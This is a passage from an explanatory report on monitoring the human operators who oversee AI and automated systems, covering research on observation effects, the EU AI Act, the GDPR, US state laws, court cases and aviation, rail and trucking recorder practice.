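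A made-up example shows how this can produce contradictory studies. Suppose that monitoring raises an expert's hit rate from 80% to 85% and lowers a novice's from 60% to 50%. In a team with equal numbers of each, the average falls from 70% to 67.5%. In a team that is two-thirds experts, it doesn't change, and in a team that is four-fifths experts, it rises from 76% to 78%. Researchers who studied different teams would disagree about whether monitoring works, even though its effects on experts and on novices were the same in every team.

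Loss of autonomy could explain why closer observation discouraged useful experiments in the factory Bernstein studied, and why people like monitoring better when they have some control over it. Loss of autonomy should matter less in work that leaves little room for judgement.

When people shift their effort towards what is measured, the behaviour behind Goodhart's law, a study's results depend on what the researcher measures. The hospital badges recorded that somebody had used a dispenser, not whether they then cleaned their hands properly. Staff who triggered it as they hurried past would have improved the figures without protecting any patients. Siegel and colleagues looked for a trade-off between quantity and quality across the studies they pooled. They found no difference between the two, as monitoring had about zero correlation with either, but this covers only the kinds of quality that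 researchers had measured.

### Operators who watch for rare AI errors

The assemblers Bernstein studied, the hospital caregivers, and Aiello and Kolb's participants all had something to do most of the time. An operator watching a reliable AI system may wait hours for an error, so applying these findings to operators takes some guesswork.

These findings probably apply best to simple actions that operators can perform whenever they choose. A driver can look at the road, and a developer can open a file before approving a change to it, much as a nurse can use a dispenser. Monitoring will probably make people do these things more often while it lasts. But an operator who tries harder may still miss a bleed on a scan or a flaw in a long program. Siegel and colleagues left studies of hand hygiene out of their meta-analysis for the related reason that hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour,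 while most jobs have many parts. A camera that makes drivers look up will therefore probably help more than one that films a radiologist reading scans.

People don't always pay attention, even when they know they are being evaluated. The testers in Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands. The experiment had no unobserved comparison group, so observation may have helped a little.

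An audience could improve or worsen operators' work, and it is hard to predict which. Finding a subtle fault is difficult, especially for a beginner, and an audience might make it harder. But long shifts are monotonous, and an audience might keep people awake. An employer who monitors both experts and trainees should compare results separately for each group and might let trainees practise with nobody watching.

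Monitoring could also change how much evidence operators want before they object. For example, an operator might catch 80% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound items. If managers begin to discipline people for misses, the operator might flag items on weaker evidence and catch 90% of faults. If the operator's ability to tell faults from sound items (d′) has not changed, the false alarm rate rises to about 11%. Among 10,000 items with 100 faults, the operator would catch 10 more faults and stop about 640 more sound items. A manager who looks only at the hit rate would conclude that monitoring has made the operator more attentive.

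Bernstein's result suggests that an employer should test whether operators catch planted errors, but give operators some freedom in how they look for them. A developer who has found a faster way to review code than the official one would be less likely to use it with a manager reading every keystroke. The comparison with the factory is imperfect, because a faulty phone is easy to find at the end of the line, while an error that an operator misses may stay hidden. Some private shortcuts, such as trusting any code that passes its tests, make supervision worse, so the planted errors have to be varied enough to expose them.

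An employer with enough operators could test the effect of monitoring directly. It would plant the same kinds of error in everyone's work and randomly divide the operators into two groups. In one group, managers would see each person's results and act on them. In the other, only a researcher would see them, and the operators would know this. The employer would compare hit rates and false alarm rates, then end the managers' access for a while to see whether any difference remained.

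Each group would need at least 290 or so planted errors to distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 70%. This is a minimum because results from the same person are not independent, so the employer should spread the errors over many operators. A large team could collect that many results within weeks, but the trial should run much longer. Even a year-long trial would have recorded the rise in hand-washing but missed the decline that began after month 20.

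## What privacy and employment law allows

An employer needs a legal right to collect the data before it can run such a trial, or monitor operators at all. The European Union expects a lot of the people who supervise AI, but it also restricts how employers may check whether they are supervising it. American law generally gives employers more freedom, though much depends on the state.

### The AI Act's oversight duties and its ban on inferring emotions

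The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess who can get a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them and being aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and the organisation must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

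None of these articles requires an employer to measure how well its operators perform. The required logs are mainly about the system, so a company could keep them properly without knowing what share of errors its operators catch.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera that detects drowsiness doesn't need that exception. Recital 18, which helps interpret the Act's rules, counts anger, sadness and satisfaction as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the recital's example of detecting fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The distinction matters because the European Commission reads the safety exception narrowly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices*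 (2025), the Commission's draft guidelines would not let an employer use emotion recognition to detect burnout or depression.

Attention is harder to classify, since it is neither on the recital's list of emotions nor obviously a physical state. A system that measures where an operator looks, and for how long, is fairly safe legally because it detects a movement, but one that labels the operator bored or frustrated is not. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines, a school may track students' gaze during an online exam but may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. An employer who buys an "engagement score" should therefore ask what the vendor calculates it from.

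The ban has applied since February 2025, but the oversight duties have not started. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, now in force, moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

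The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, and don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. So until December 2027, an employer can break the AI Act by reading its operators' emotions, but mostly not by putting an incompetent operator in charge of a stand-alone system. (Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, may still forbid it.)

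Cars fall largely outside these duties because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-safety law. The regulation that requires distraction warnings in new cars also requires those systems to delete their data immediately after processing and not to make it available to third parties. An employer therefore can't readily get records from the camera that comes with a company car, and would have to install another system and justify it under data protection law.

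### Cabin video and a deleted score under the GDPR

Suppose a European delivery company has vans that steer themselves on motorways while a driver supervises. To monitor the drivers, the company could film them throughout the shift and keep the video for 30 days. Or it could install a device that analyses camera images on board, warns the driver and keeps a running attention score, which it deletes after the shift. Both options involve processing personal data, even if no image leaves the van, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both.

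The company needs a lawful basis, which could realistically be the driver's consent, a legal obligation or the company's legitimate interest. In June 2026, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, examined the last two in a similar case. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2026) concerns the security company Securitas, which had tested cameras aimed at its patrol car drivers. The case was not about automated driving.

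In December 2024, the cameras recorded for about two weeks in some 53 cars driven by 119 employees. That month, and again in April and May 2025, software checked for phone use, inattention, missing seat belts and, for a time, smoking as they happened. The car first showed the driver a warning icon. If the driver did not correct the behaviour within 10 to 20 seconds, the car gave another warning and the system registered the event.

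Securitas argued that Swedish workplace-safety law obliged it to prevent accidents. IMY replied that more intrusive monitoring requires a more precise legal obligation, so that people can foresee what will happen to them, and that the safety rules were too general. An employer who cited the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight to justify a camera would probably get the same answer, since Articles 14 and 26 are also general. The duty to keep a system's logs for six months is much more precise, but it justifies keeping only those logs.

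An employer that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions. Its interest must be real and lawful. The monitoring must be necessary, meaning that the employer could not reasonably achieve the same result as effectively by less intrusive means. And the employees' rights must not outweigh the employer's interest.

Securitas met the first condition because it wanted to reduce damage and investigate incidents. IMY found some support for necessity, since the company had already tried information campaigns, written rules and other sensors without enough success. But the monitoring failed the third condition. Drivers had to sit in front of the camera to do their jobs, often alone and for long periods. The camera monitored their behaviour continuously, and some of the warnings went to their employer. Securitas had encrypted the clips, locked up the memory cards and limited who could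 see the footage, which satisfied IMY on data security but did not make the monitoring lawful.

The table applies these tests to the delivery company.

| Test | Video of the whole shift, kept for 30 days | Score kept in the van and deleted after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Legitimate interest, which the drivers' privacy probably outweighs | Legitimate interest, with a better chance |
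| Necessity | Doubtful, since warnings can prevent crashes without stored video | Easier to show if simpler measures have failed |
| Proportionality | Poor, because a manager can search hours of footage of one person | Better, because nobody can search past shifts, but the camera still watches continuously |
| Impact assessment | Required | Almost certainly required |

Whether the video is necessary depends largely on the company's purpose. If it wants to prevent crashes, a live warning does more than footage that someone may review days later. If it wants to investigate crashes, a recorder that saves the seconds around an impact would usually be enough. Video of the whole shift is easier to defend as a way to study drivers' habits, but a company can do that with a short sample.

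The score might not pass either. IMY also found Securitas in breach for April and May 2025, when recording was off and only real-time detection was running. But that system registered events and passed some warnings to the employer. If only the driver sees the score, the company removes one of the features that counted against Securitas. The company could reduce the intrusion further by switching the camera on only while the van is steering itself, when its case for monitoring attention is also strongest.

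An earlier Swedish case supports deleting results quickly. IMY's *Administrative fines against two companies in the SL Group* (2025) reports fines of 75,000 kronor each for two public transport companies that had tested ship captains for alcohol. IMY accepted that employers may have a legitimate interest in such tests, but not that they needed to collect and store the results. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Swedish SA*, adds that the companies had kept the results for months, and cites the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, which cover health data. A stored history of a driver's drowsiness might fall under those rules too, for instance if it pointed to a sleep disorder.

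Deletion also destroys evidence that could help the driver. If the device gives false warnings to people who wear glasses, the company may not notice, and a driver who disputes a warning has no evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to save the data from a short period around a crash and to check the device's false alarm rate in a separate, time-limited test.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, and systematic monitoring of employees usually qualifies. The company has to describe the monitoring, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will address them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before it starts monitoring. An assessment that gives the device's measured hit rate and false alarm rate would be much more convincing than one that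 repeats the vendor's claims. It is hard to argue that a company needs a device that misses most inattention.

IMY gave Securitas only a reprimand because the project was small, short and already over. It added that systematic unlawful monitoring of employees should normally lead to a substantial fine. A company that installs cameras permanently is therefore less likely to be treated as leniently.

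The monitoring tool may itself be a high-risk system under the AI Act, which lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. From December 2027, an employer that scores operators with such a tool would need a competent person to oversee the scoring and would have to keep the tool's logs for six months. That seems to conflict with deleting scores after each shift. The employer can probably do both by logging when the device was on, its software version and its faults, without keeping a history of each driver's attention.

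### Why employees' consent is weak

European regulators advise employers against relying on consent for most data processing at work. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if people give it freely and can withdraw it at any time, and employees often can't refuse without worrying about their jobs. Securitas did not claim to have its drivers' consent. IMY stressed how much employees depend on their employer and noted that they may be reluctant to object to cameras or complain about them.

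Consent would also be an impractical basis for monitoring, even where it was valid. Operators who refuse may differ from those who agree, and anyone could withdraw consent after a bad week. Consent is better suited to optional uses, such as letting a training department use a clip of someone's work, as long as refusing has no consequences.

Employers have a separate duty to tell people about the monitoring, whatever its lawful basis. A signature on a notice shows that the operator received the information, not that the monitoring is lawful.

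### Notice and hidden cameras

Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights show that whether monitoring is lawful depends heavily on what employees knew about it. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom. Its rulings are against states, but national courts have to take the same principles into account when employees sue.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had asked a sales engineer to set up a messaging account to answer customers. It recorded his messages for several days, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. He knew that the company banned private use, but the European Court of Human Rights held that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It found a violation of his right to private life because the Romanian courts had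 not properly examined whether the company had told him about the monitoring in advance, how intrusive it was and whether a milder method would have worked. It said national courts should also consider the employer's reasons, the consequences for the employee and the safeguards against abuse.

A rule against using phones in the cab, or against carelessly approving an AI agent's actions, doesn't by itself entitle an employer to record everything that might reveal a breach. For a developer who supervises an AI agent, logging the approval prompts is safer than recording the whole screen, which will also show private messages.

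In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), by contrast, the court found no violation of employees' right to private life. A supermarket was losing up to about €25,000 of stock a month. Its manager told staff about new cameras covering the entrances but hid others aimed at the tills. After ten days of filming, the company dismissed 14 employees for theft. The court reasoned that the company had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the filming was short and covered an area open to the public, few people watched the footage, and the company used it only to identify the thieves. But the court warned that the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough to justify hidden cameras.

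Ordinary inattention is a much weaker reason for covert filming than theft on that scale. An employer might be able to defend a short covert recording if it had good evidence that a particular operator was deliberately letting faults through. It would find it much harder to defend hidden cameras filming everyone to find out who daydreams. Planted errors fit these principles better as long as the employer announces the programme, because hiding which items are planted reveals nothing about anyone's private life.

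### Performance data in Amazon's French warehouses

The same tests apply to performance logs. In December 2023, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, largely over data from the handheld scanners that warehouse staff use to record each item they move.

CNIL objected to three of Amazon's indicators. One flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which Amazon treated as a sign of careless work. The other two recorded when a scanner had been idle for between one and ten minutes, and for ten minutes or more. CNIL thought such precise measurements could make employees feel they had to justify every short break. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and the resulting statistics on each worker for 31 days. It reasoned that supervisors could use live data to help someone who was struggling, but needed only a selection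 of totals, such as weekly ones, to assess or train staff.

Amazon disputed the findings and took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. CNIL's decision is therefore better evidence of how a regulator may apply the tests than of settled law on any one indicator.

The Amazon case still matters to employers who time operators, because a rule that flags any approval given within a second of the prompt closely resembles Amazon's 1.25-second indicator. An employer whose developers approve an AI agent's commands has a stronger safety argument than a warehouse, since a command approved in haste may delete a database. But its legal position would be stronger if it kept only weekly medians for each person and looked at individual times only after an incident or in a planned audit. It can keep the agent's detailed log for longer if it replaces the developer's name with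 a code and restricts who can match the code to the name.

Operators can also ask for their own data. Legal 500's *Workplace Data Privacy And AI Update No. 8, October 2026* (2026) reports that the Belgian regulator ordered an employer to give a worker five years of timesheets, rejecting the argument that the request was excessive. An employer who keeps records of every click for years should expect similar requests.

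### California's laws of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed three laws that affect operator monitoring. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data on their nervous systems. AB 1331 concerns surveillance in bathrooms. SB 947 regulates the use of automated scores in discipline and dismissal. The first two take effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 947 on 1 July 2027.

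AB 1883 is narrower than many accounts of it suggest, partly because the legislature amended it so often. LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026) lists six rounds of amendments between March and August. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Neural data comes from measuring the nervous system directly, for example with a headband that records brain waves, so a camera that infers drowsiness from someone's eyelids does not collect it.

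The law also does not prohibit surveillance tools used to ensure safety, or any other tool that does neither of the two banned things. An employer could apparently infer emotions if it did so for safety, because otherwise the separate mention of safety would add nothing. The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) support this reading. One allowed safety tools only if their AI made no inferences from emotions or neural data, and the legislature later removed that condition.

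Legal 500's *New California Laws Focus Heavily On AI In The Workplace* (2026) suggests that the safety exception may cover fatigue monitoring for drivers. Such monitoring may not need the exception, since tiredness is arguably not an emotional state. But the law doesn't define safety, so an employer who scored the mood of office staff and called it a safety measure would be taking a risk.

Law firms disagree on whether AB 1883 lets employees sue. One summary published by the National Law Review finds no private right of action, while another in the National Law Review (2026) finds one. The statute better supports the first reading, because it authorises the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce the law, and its rules on injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees refer only to actions that these officials bring. In March 2026, the bill still had a clause that let workers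 sue for damages, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883* (2026), but the legislature later struck it out.

The disagreement probably comes from a sentence that remains, under which an employee, the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor "may recover a penalty", either as a payment to the employee or as a civil penalty, but not both. This lets an employee receive money but leaves unclear how to claim it. Another route, noted in the first of the two summaries, is the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which allows individuals to pursue penalties under the Labor Code on the state's behalf. An employer should therefore not assume that only officials can bring a claim.

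The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law doesn't define how to count violations. If an employer unlawfully scored the emotions of 100 employees over 250 shifts each, the maximum would be $50,000 if each employee counted as one violation and $12.5 million if each employee's shifts counted separately.

AB 1331 will matter less to most employers. Earlier versions covered places like locker rooms and break rooms, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* describes a right to leave tracking devices behind when off duty. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), covers only workplace bathrooms. An operator who wears a fatigue sensor will generally be able to take it off before entering one. Employers can require staff to keep a badge or personal alarm with them there for identification or safety, but only if it records no sound or video and has no built-in AI.

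SB 947 matters more for performance logs and attention scores. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely on the basis of an automated decision system. That term includes software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation to assist such a decision, but not a plain database. A log of a developer's approvals is therefore probably outside the law, while a program that turns the log into an "oversight score" is covered once a manager uses the score for discipline.

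If the employer relies primarily on the score, a person must corroborate it with the underlying data or other evidence, such as the employee's work or a witness interview. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for that decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on an automated system and that a person reviewed the result, and must describe the employee's data on request. The law doesn't define "primarily", but in a dispute, once it is clear that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the score or that it followed the rules.

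If a camera system reports 20 lapses of attention by one driver, a reviewer would need to look at the images to know how many were real, because about three in four warnings were false in the earlier example. If the device has deleted the images, the employer may be unable to check the count. A score deleted after each shift is also of little use for discipline, which is an advantage if the employer has promised to use it only for safety. Reviewers may start to confirm scores out of habit, and the law does not require any test of how often they catch a wrong score.

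### Illinois and driver cameras

Illinois has had a stricter law on biometric data since 2008. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to notify people in writing and get a written release before it scans their face geometry. The company must also publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. People can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one.

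Truck drivers have used the law against suppliers of cab cameras, including Samsara and Lytx (formerly DriveCam, which supplied the recorders in the trucking study described earlier). In 2022, a federal judge in *Karling v. Samsara* refused to dismiss a driver's claim that the company's camera had scanned his face without the required notice and release. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Samsara had broken the law.

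The Illinois law most clearly covers cameras that recognise which driver is at the wheel, because they have to compare facial features with a stored template. A camera that only estimates where the driver is looking may not need to identify anybody, and in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) a federal appeals court in California held that the law did not cover face data that could not identify a person. That ruling doesn't bind the Illinois courts. An employer who doesn't need face recognition can reduce the risk by switching it off and letting drivers log in with a code.

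Unlike the GDPR, the Illinois law expressly allows an employer to make the written release a condition of employment, so a driver who wants the job may have to sign. A trucking company can therefore comply with a properly worded form, but the form doesn't limit how closely the company watches the driver. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that every scan without a release could count as a separate violation, and the legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company. Even with that limit, a company that failed to get releases from 1,000 drivers could owe $1 million to $5 million.

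### The British consultation

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main tests after leaving the EU, but the AI Act does not apply to monitoring there. Legal 500's October update reports that the government has consulted on ways to regulate workplace monitoring technology, including a possible legal duty to consult and negotiate with workers' representatives. The consultation does not change what employers may do. Such a duty would go further than the AI Act, which only requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

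## Who controls the records and how they may be used

An employer can comply with all these laws and still have operators who try to defeat its monitoring. Operators may accept that a record makes the work safer but still fear losing their jobs because of it. That fear is a safety problem because a record usually shows what happened, but only the operator can explain why. An operator who expects punishment will explain less, and may cover the camera or answer prompts in whatever way looks best in the log.

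Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001, a new law made the reports confidential and protected people who filed them promptly. Controllers filed more than 900 in the first year. They were almost certainly reporting a larger share of their mistakes, but the protection may not explain the whole increase, because the law also penalised anyone who failed to report.

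Companies can react to fear in the same way. An industry committee that advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on flight recorders knows of aviation companies that have the equipment to record flight data but refuse to do so because they worry about liability (FAA, *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report*, 2025). The committee considers this worse in many respects than having no equipment at all.

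### How airlines monitor flight data

Airlines collect detailed data on how their pilots fly, and pilots' unions have largely accepted this because of who holds the data and what the airline may do with it. International rules require flight data monitoring for large airliners, although it is voluntary in the United States. The process varies but usually has four steps.

A recorder on the aircraft saves measurements such as altitude, airspeed and engine power. After the flight, software compares them with set limits and might flag an approach that was still 20 knots too fast at 500 feet. Analysts who can't see the pilots' names then check whether the deviation was real and look for similar ones. If many crews approach the same runway too fast, the published procedure may be the cause.

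When analysts need to know why something happened, they ask a gatekeeper, usually a pilot whom the union has chosen or approved. The gatekeeper is one of very few people who can identify the crew. He or she calls them and passes on their explanation without their names, for instance that a controller had asked them to keep their speed up.

An agreement between the airline and the union typically rules out discipline based on the data, except for deliberate or reckless acts, but allows extra training. The FAA also promises not to penalise the airline or its pilots using data from programmes it has approved, unless an act was criminal or deliberate.

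A company whose developers approve an AI agent's commands could copy most of this. Software would flag, say, deletions that a developer approved within a second. Analysts would see a code in place of the developer's name, and a colleague the developers trust would ask that person what happened. Keeping developers anonymous is harder in a small company. A crew is hard to identify at an airline with 5,000 pilots, but if only one developer works nights, the time of an approval reveals who gave it. A small company may have to send its records to an outside analyst and show its managers only monthly totals.

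A promise not to punish operators needs a different justification when mistakes are detected automatically. If Danish air traffic controllers didn't report a mistake, the authorities might never learn of it. A flight recorder captures an approach flown too fast whether or not the crew reports it. But a crew that fears punishment may not explain why they flew too fast, and the airline may then be unable to fix the cause. An employer that learns little from operators' explanations loses less by punishing them, but punishment still gives operators a reason to manipulate the log.

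The committee explains that an FAA regulation shields safety data from disclosure only if companies submit it voluntarily. In *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the NTSB calls for the FAA to make flight data monitoring compulsory for charter and similar companies, which would end that protection for their data. The committee wants the FAA to protect data collected under compulsory programmes too. One passage of its report supports making these programmes compulsory, but another recommends only encouraging them.

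### The dispute over cockpit video

Pilots' unions have been much less willing to accept cameras. In April 2000, NTSB chairman Jim Hall asked the FAA to require cockpit image recorders while his agency was investigating the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990. The crash had killed all 217 people on board, and Egyptian authorities refused to accept that it might have been deliberate, as The Air Current recounts. The FAA referred the request to a technical committee, which concluded in December 2001 that image recording was feasible. The NTSB has continued to ask for cameras, and Runway Girl Network quotes its request that companies fit crash-protected ones to all commercial aircraft already required to carry both voice and data recorders.

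The argument for cockpit video is that the other recorders leave gaps. After a 2019 crash that killed three people, the NTSB could not establish everything the captain had done or what the displays had shown, Air Freight News reports. Before the Air India crash of June 2025, the engines' fuel switches moved to "cutoff". One pilot asked the other why he had moved them, and the other denied doing so, according to NDTV's *flydubai Scare Renews Debate Over Cockpit Video Recorders*. A camera might have shown who was right. The Independent's *Would cockpit video recorders help plane crash investigators?* describes an Australian case in which video helped investigators after a helicopter broke up in mid-air in 2023. The helicopter's factory-fitted camera showed that the pilot, who was alone, had spent much of the time using a phone, eating and drinking.

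The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, has called cockpit video an invasion of privacy and its information "imprecise", according to FlightGlobal. The second complaint has some merit. The FAA's committee notes that when a pilot's foot is on a moving rudder pedal, video can't show whether the foot is pushing the pedal or following it. Rosenkrans (2007) reports that research by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority found some benefit from cockpit video, but less than some accident investigators had claimed.

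In August 2025, the committee advised the FAA not to require cameras in airliners, mainly because it did not believe anyone could keep the images confidential. The committee was not neutral, since it included unions that represent people who would be filmed, and aviation companies and manufacturers, some of which would have to pay for the cameras. But its concern had a basis, because cockpit audio from several crashes, including Germanwings Flight 9525, had leaked to the media despite international rules. The committee preferred to record what the displays show and when switches move. That would have filled one of the gaps in the 2019 case, but it would not show which pilot moved a switch.

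The same committee wants compulsory cameras in charter helicopters, partly so that companies can regularly evaluate what crews do, which is the use airline pilots fear. Many of these helicopters have no other recorder, so a camera would add more information there than in an airliner. But a leaked video would be just as painful for a helicopter pilot's family. Separate working groups wrote the two recommendations, and the committee did not fully reconcile them.

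The United States still does not require cockpit video in airliners. In 2026, after a pilot stabbed his colleague during a FlyDubai flight, the FAA said it was still reviewing the committee's advice. Regulators also wait for one another. In 2005, the Canadian regulator said that any rule of its own would depend on internationally agreed requirements (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 2026).

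Flight data monitoring may have been easier for pilots to accept because an airline can remove a pilot's name from a table of speeds. It is much harder to hide the identities of two pilots on video from colleagues who know them, so their privacy would depend almost entirely on rules about who may watch the recordings.

### Cameras in locomotives

US train crews have been less successful in keeping cameras out. In 2008, a commuter train engineer in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while texting, and the resulting collision killed 25 people. The NTSB later recommended that railroads install crew-facing cameras in locomotive cabs and regularly review the recordings to check that crews were following the rules, not only to investigate crashes. In 2015, Congress required such cameras on passenger trains, and a 2023 federal rule gave railroads until October 2027 to install them. The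 rule doesn't cover freight trains, but large freight railroads had already installed many cameras voluntarily.

The law allows railroads to use the recordings to check compliance with safety rules, investigate accidents and document crimes, but forbids using them to retaliate against an employee. This protects engineers less than a typical flight data agreement protects pilots. Disciplining an engineer for a mistake isn't necessarily retaliation, and the law does not require a gatekeeper between the engineer and the manager. Texting while driving a train is a deliberate violation, which airline agreements don't protect either, but a manager who searches the footage for phones will also see the crew's honest mistakes.

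### Truckers' views of driver-facing cameras

In 2023, the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), a trucking industry research group, published a survey on cameras that film truck drivers. FleetOwner reports that the 650 drivers who worked with one gave it an average rating of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10. ATRI attributes the low score partly to privacy concerns and partly to limited experience, confusion about the different systems and unclear company policies. Long-haul drivers also have a reason to object that most workers don't, because most of them eat and sleep in the cab (Morris, 2015).

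Women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did. Several complained of voyeurism, comments about their appearance and sexual harassment by employees who reviewed the footage. Truckers News' *Privacy a top concern for truckers' dislike of driver-facing cameras* reports average approval of 1.98 among women and 2.27 among men. The overall average was 2.24, so women must have made up roughly a tenth of respondents, or about 65 people. That is too few to estimate how common such abuse is, but the complaints justify checking what reviewers do with footage.

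Drivers' ratings also varied with how companies used the cameras. Trucknews' *Truckers not fans of driver-facing cameras due to privacy concerns* reports that approval was 22% higher when the camera saved only clips of particular events than when it recorded continuously, and 87% higher when companies used the footage for preventive safety programmes, training and coaching. Even an 87% increase can leave approval low, since a rating of 2 out of 10 would rise only to about 3.7. Companies that coach their drivers may also treat them better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

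Some changes are easy to make. ATRI recommends switching the camera off whenever the truck is parked so that it doesn't film people sleeping. ATRI's *Highlighted Research* reports that drivers, lawyers and insurance experts agreed that, as far as possible, only safety managers should have access to the footage.

The cameras may prevent crashes despite their low approval. Morris mentions a food distributor whose accidents fell by 22% in its first two years with them, though that is one company without a comparison. ATRI has begun a study of companies' safety records before and after they installed cameras, and of how they manage the data. It was collecting responses until 24 July 2026, according to CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles*. Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* reports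 anecdotal signs that acceptance is growing.

### Just culture and recklessness

Agreements like those on flight data are based on a principle called "just culture". EU aviation law defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

An operator who misses a subtle bleed on a head scan has made an honest mistake, while one who lets faults through for money has committed misconduct. For harder cases between these extremes, the psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, in which the reviewer considers whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual does little good, because a replacement would probably do the same.

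In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. If developers at work behave similarly, the test would excuse a developer who approves one, and the employer should change how it asks for approval. The test works less well for an operator who plays a television programme while supervising a self-driving car. If half the operators did this, the test would excuse each of them, even though they all knew the rule and the danger. The employer could reasonably discipline them, but should also ask which managers knew and did nothing.

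Operators will want to know who decides whether they were reckless. If a manager can decide alone, the protection depends on that manager keeping their word. A panel of managers and operators' representatives would be more credible, especially if it judged cases without knowing the names or outcomes. The gatekeeper also needs clear instructions for emergencies. If the records suggest that somebody is drunk at work, the gatekeeper should have that person taken off the job immediately, and the panel can decide about discipline later.

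### When a court demands the records

An employer's promises about how it will use recordings do not bind a court. When the FAA first required cockpit voice recorders in 1964, it announced that it would not use the recordings to penalise pilots but admitted that it could not bind the courts. Federal law now forbids the NTSB from publishing the recordings, but a judge can still give them to the parties in a lawsuit, under restrictions, if a fair trial requires it.

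Courts have also disagreed about protecting the safety reports that pilots file in confidence, so a pilot who files one can't be sure who will read it. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida gave such reports limited protection. After a Comair crash in Kentucky in 2006, another federal court ordered the airline to hand them over.

Video of truck drivers can help or hurt a company in a lawsuit, lawyers and claims specialists told the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The footage can clear a driver, but people suing the company can also obtain it and use a long history of small lapses to argue negligence. ATRI (2024) advises companies that don't want to film drivers to document other safety procedures that make the cameras unnecessary. Any company that records video should set a deletion schedule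 in advance and suspend deletion when it expects a lawsuit, because a court may punish the company for destroying evidence.

The records can also lead to a criminal case. In 2023, the operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Police had relied on the cabin video and her streaming records. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, whose managers had rarely looked at such video.

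India's Supreme Court is considering who may see the recordings from the Air India crash. *SC Told* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the country's accident investigators told the court in July that the law forbids publishing cockpit audio or images. They argued that people would become guarded or stop cooperating if their statements could come out in litigation. Rai, in *Why AAIB won't release AI171 cockpit recordings as probe nears end*, reports that the petitioners include the captain's father and the Federation of Indian Pilots. They want an independent committee under a retired judge to investigate, and have asked the court to give it the recordings. So pilots' organisations do not always want recordings withheld, and these petitioners seem to distrust the people who hold them.

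### Function creep, leaks and coercion

Function creep is the use of data for a purpose it was not collected for. It can happen without bad intent. A company might time approvals to decide when developers need a break, then face budget cuts and use the same data to rank its staff. The FAA's committee thinks cockpit voice recordings have already lost some of their promised protection. It worries that employers would use video to discipline pilots who had not been in an accident.

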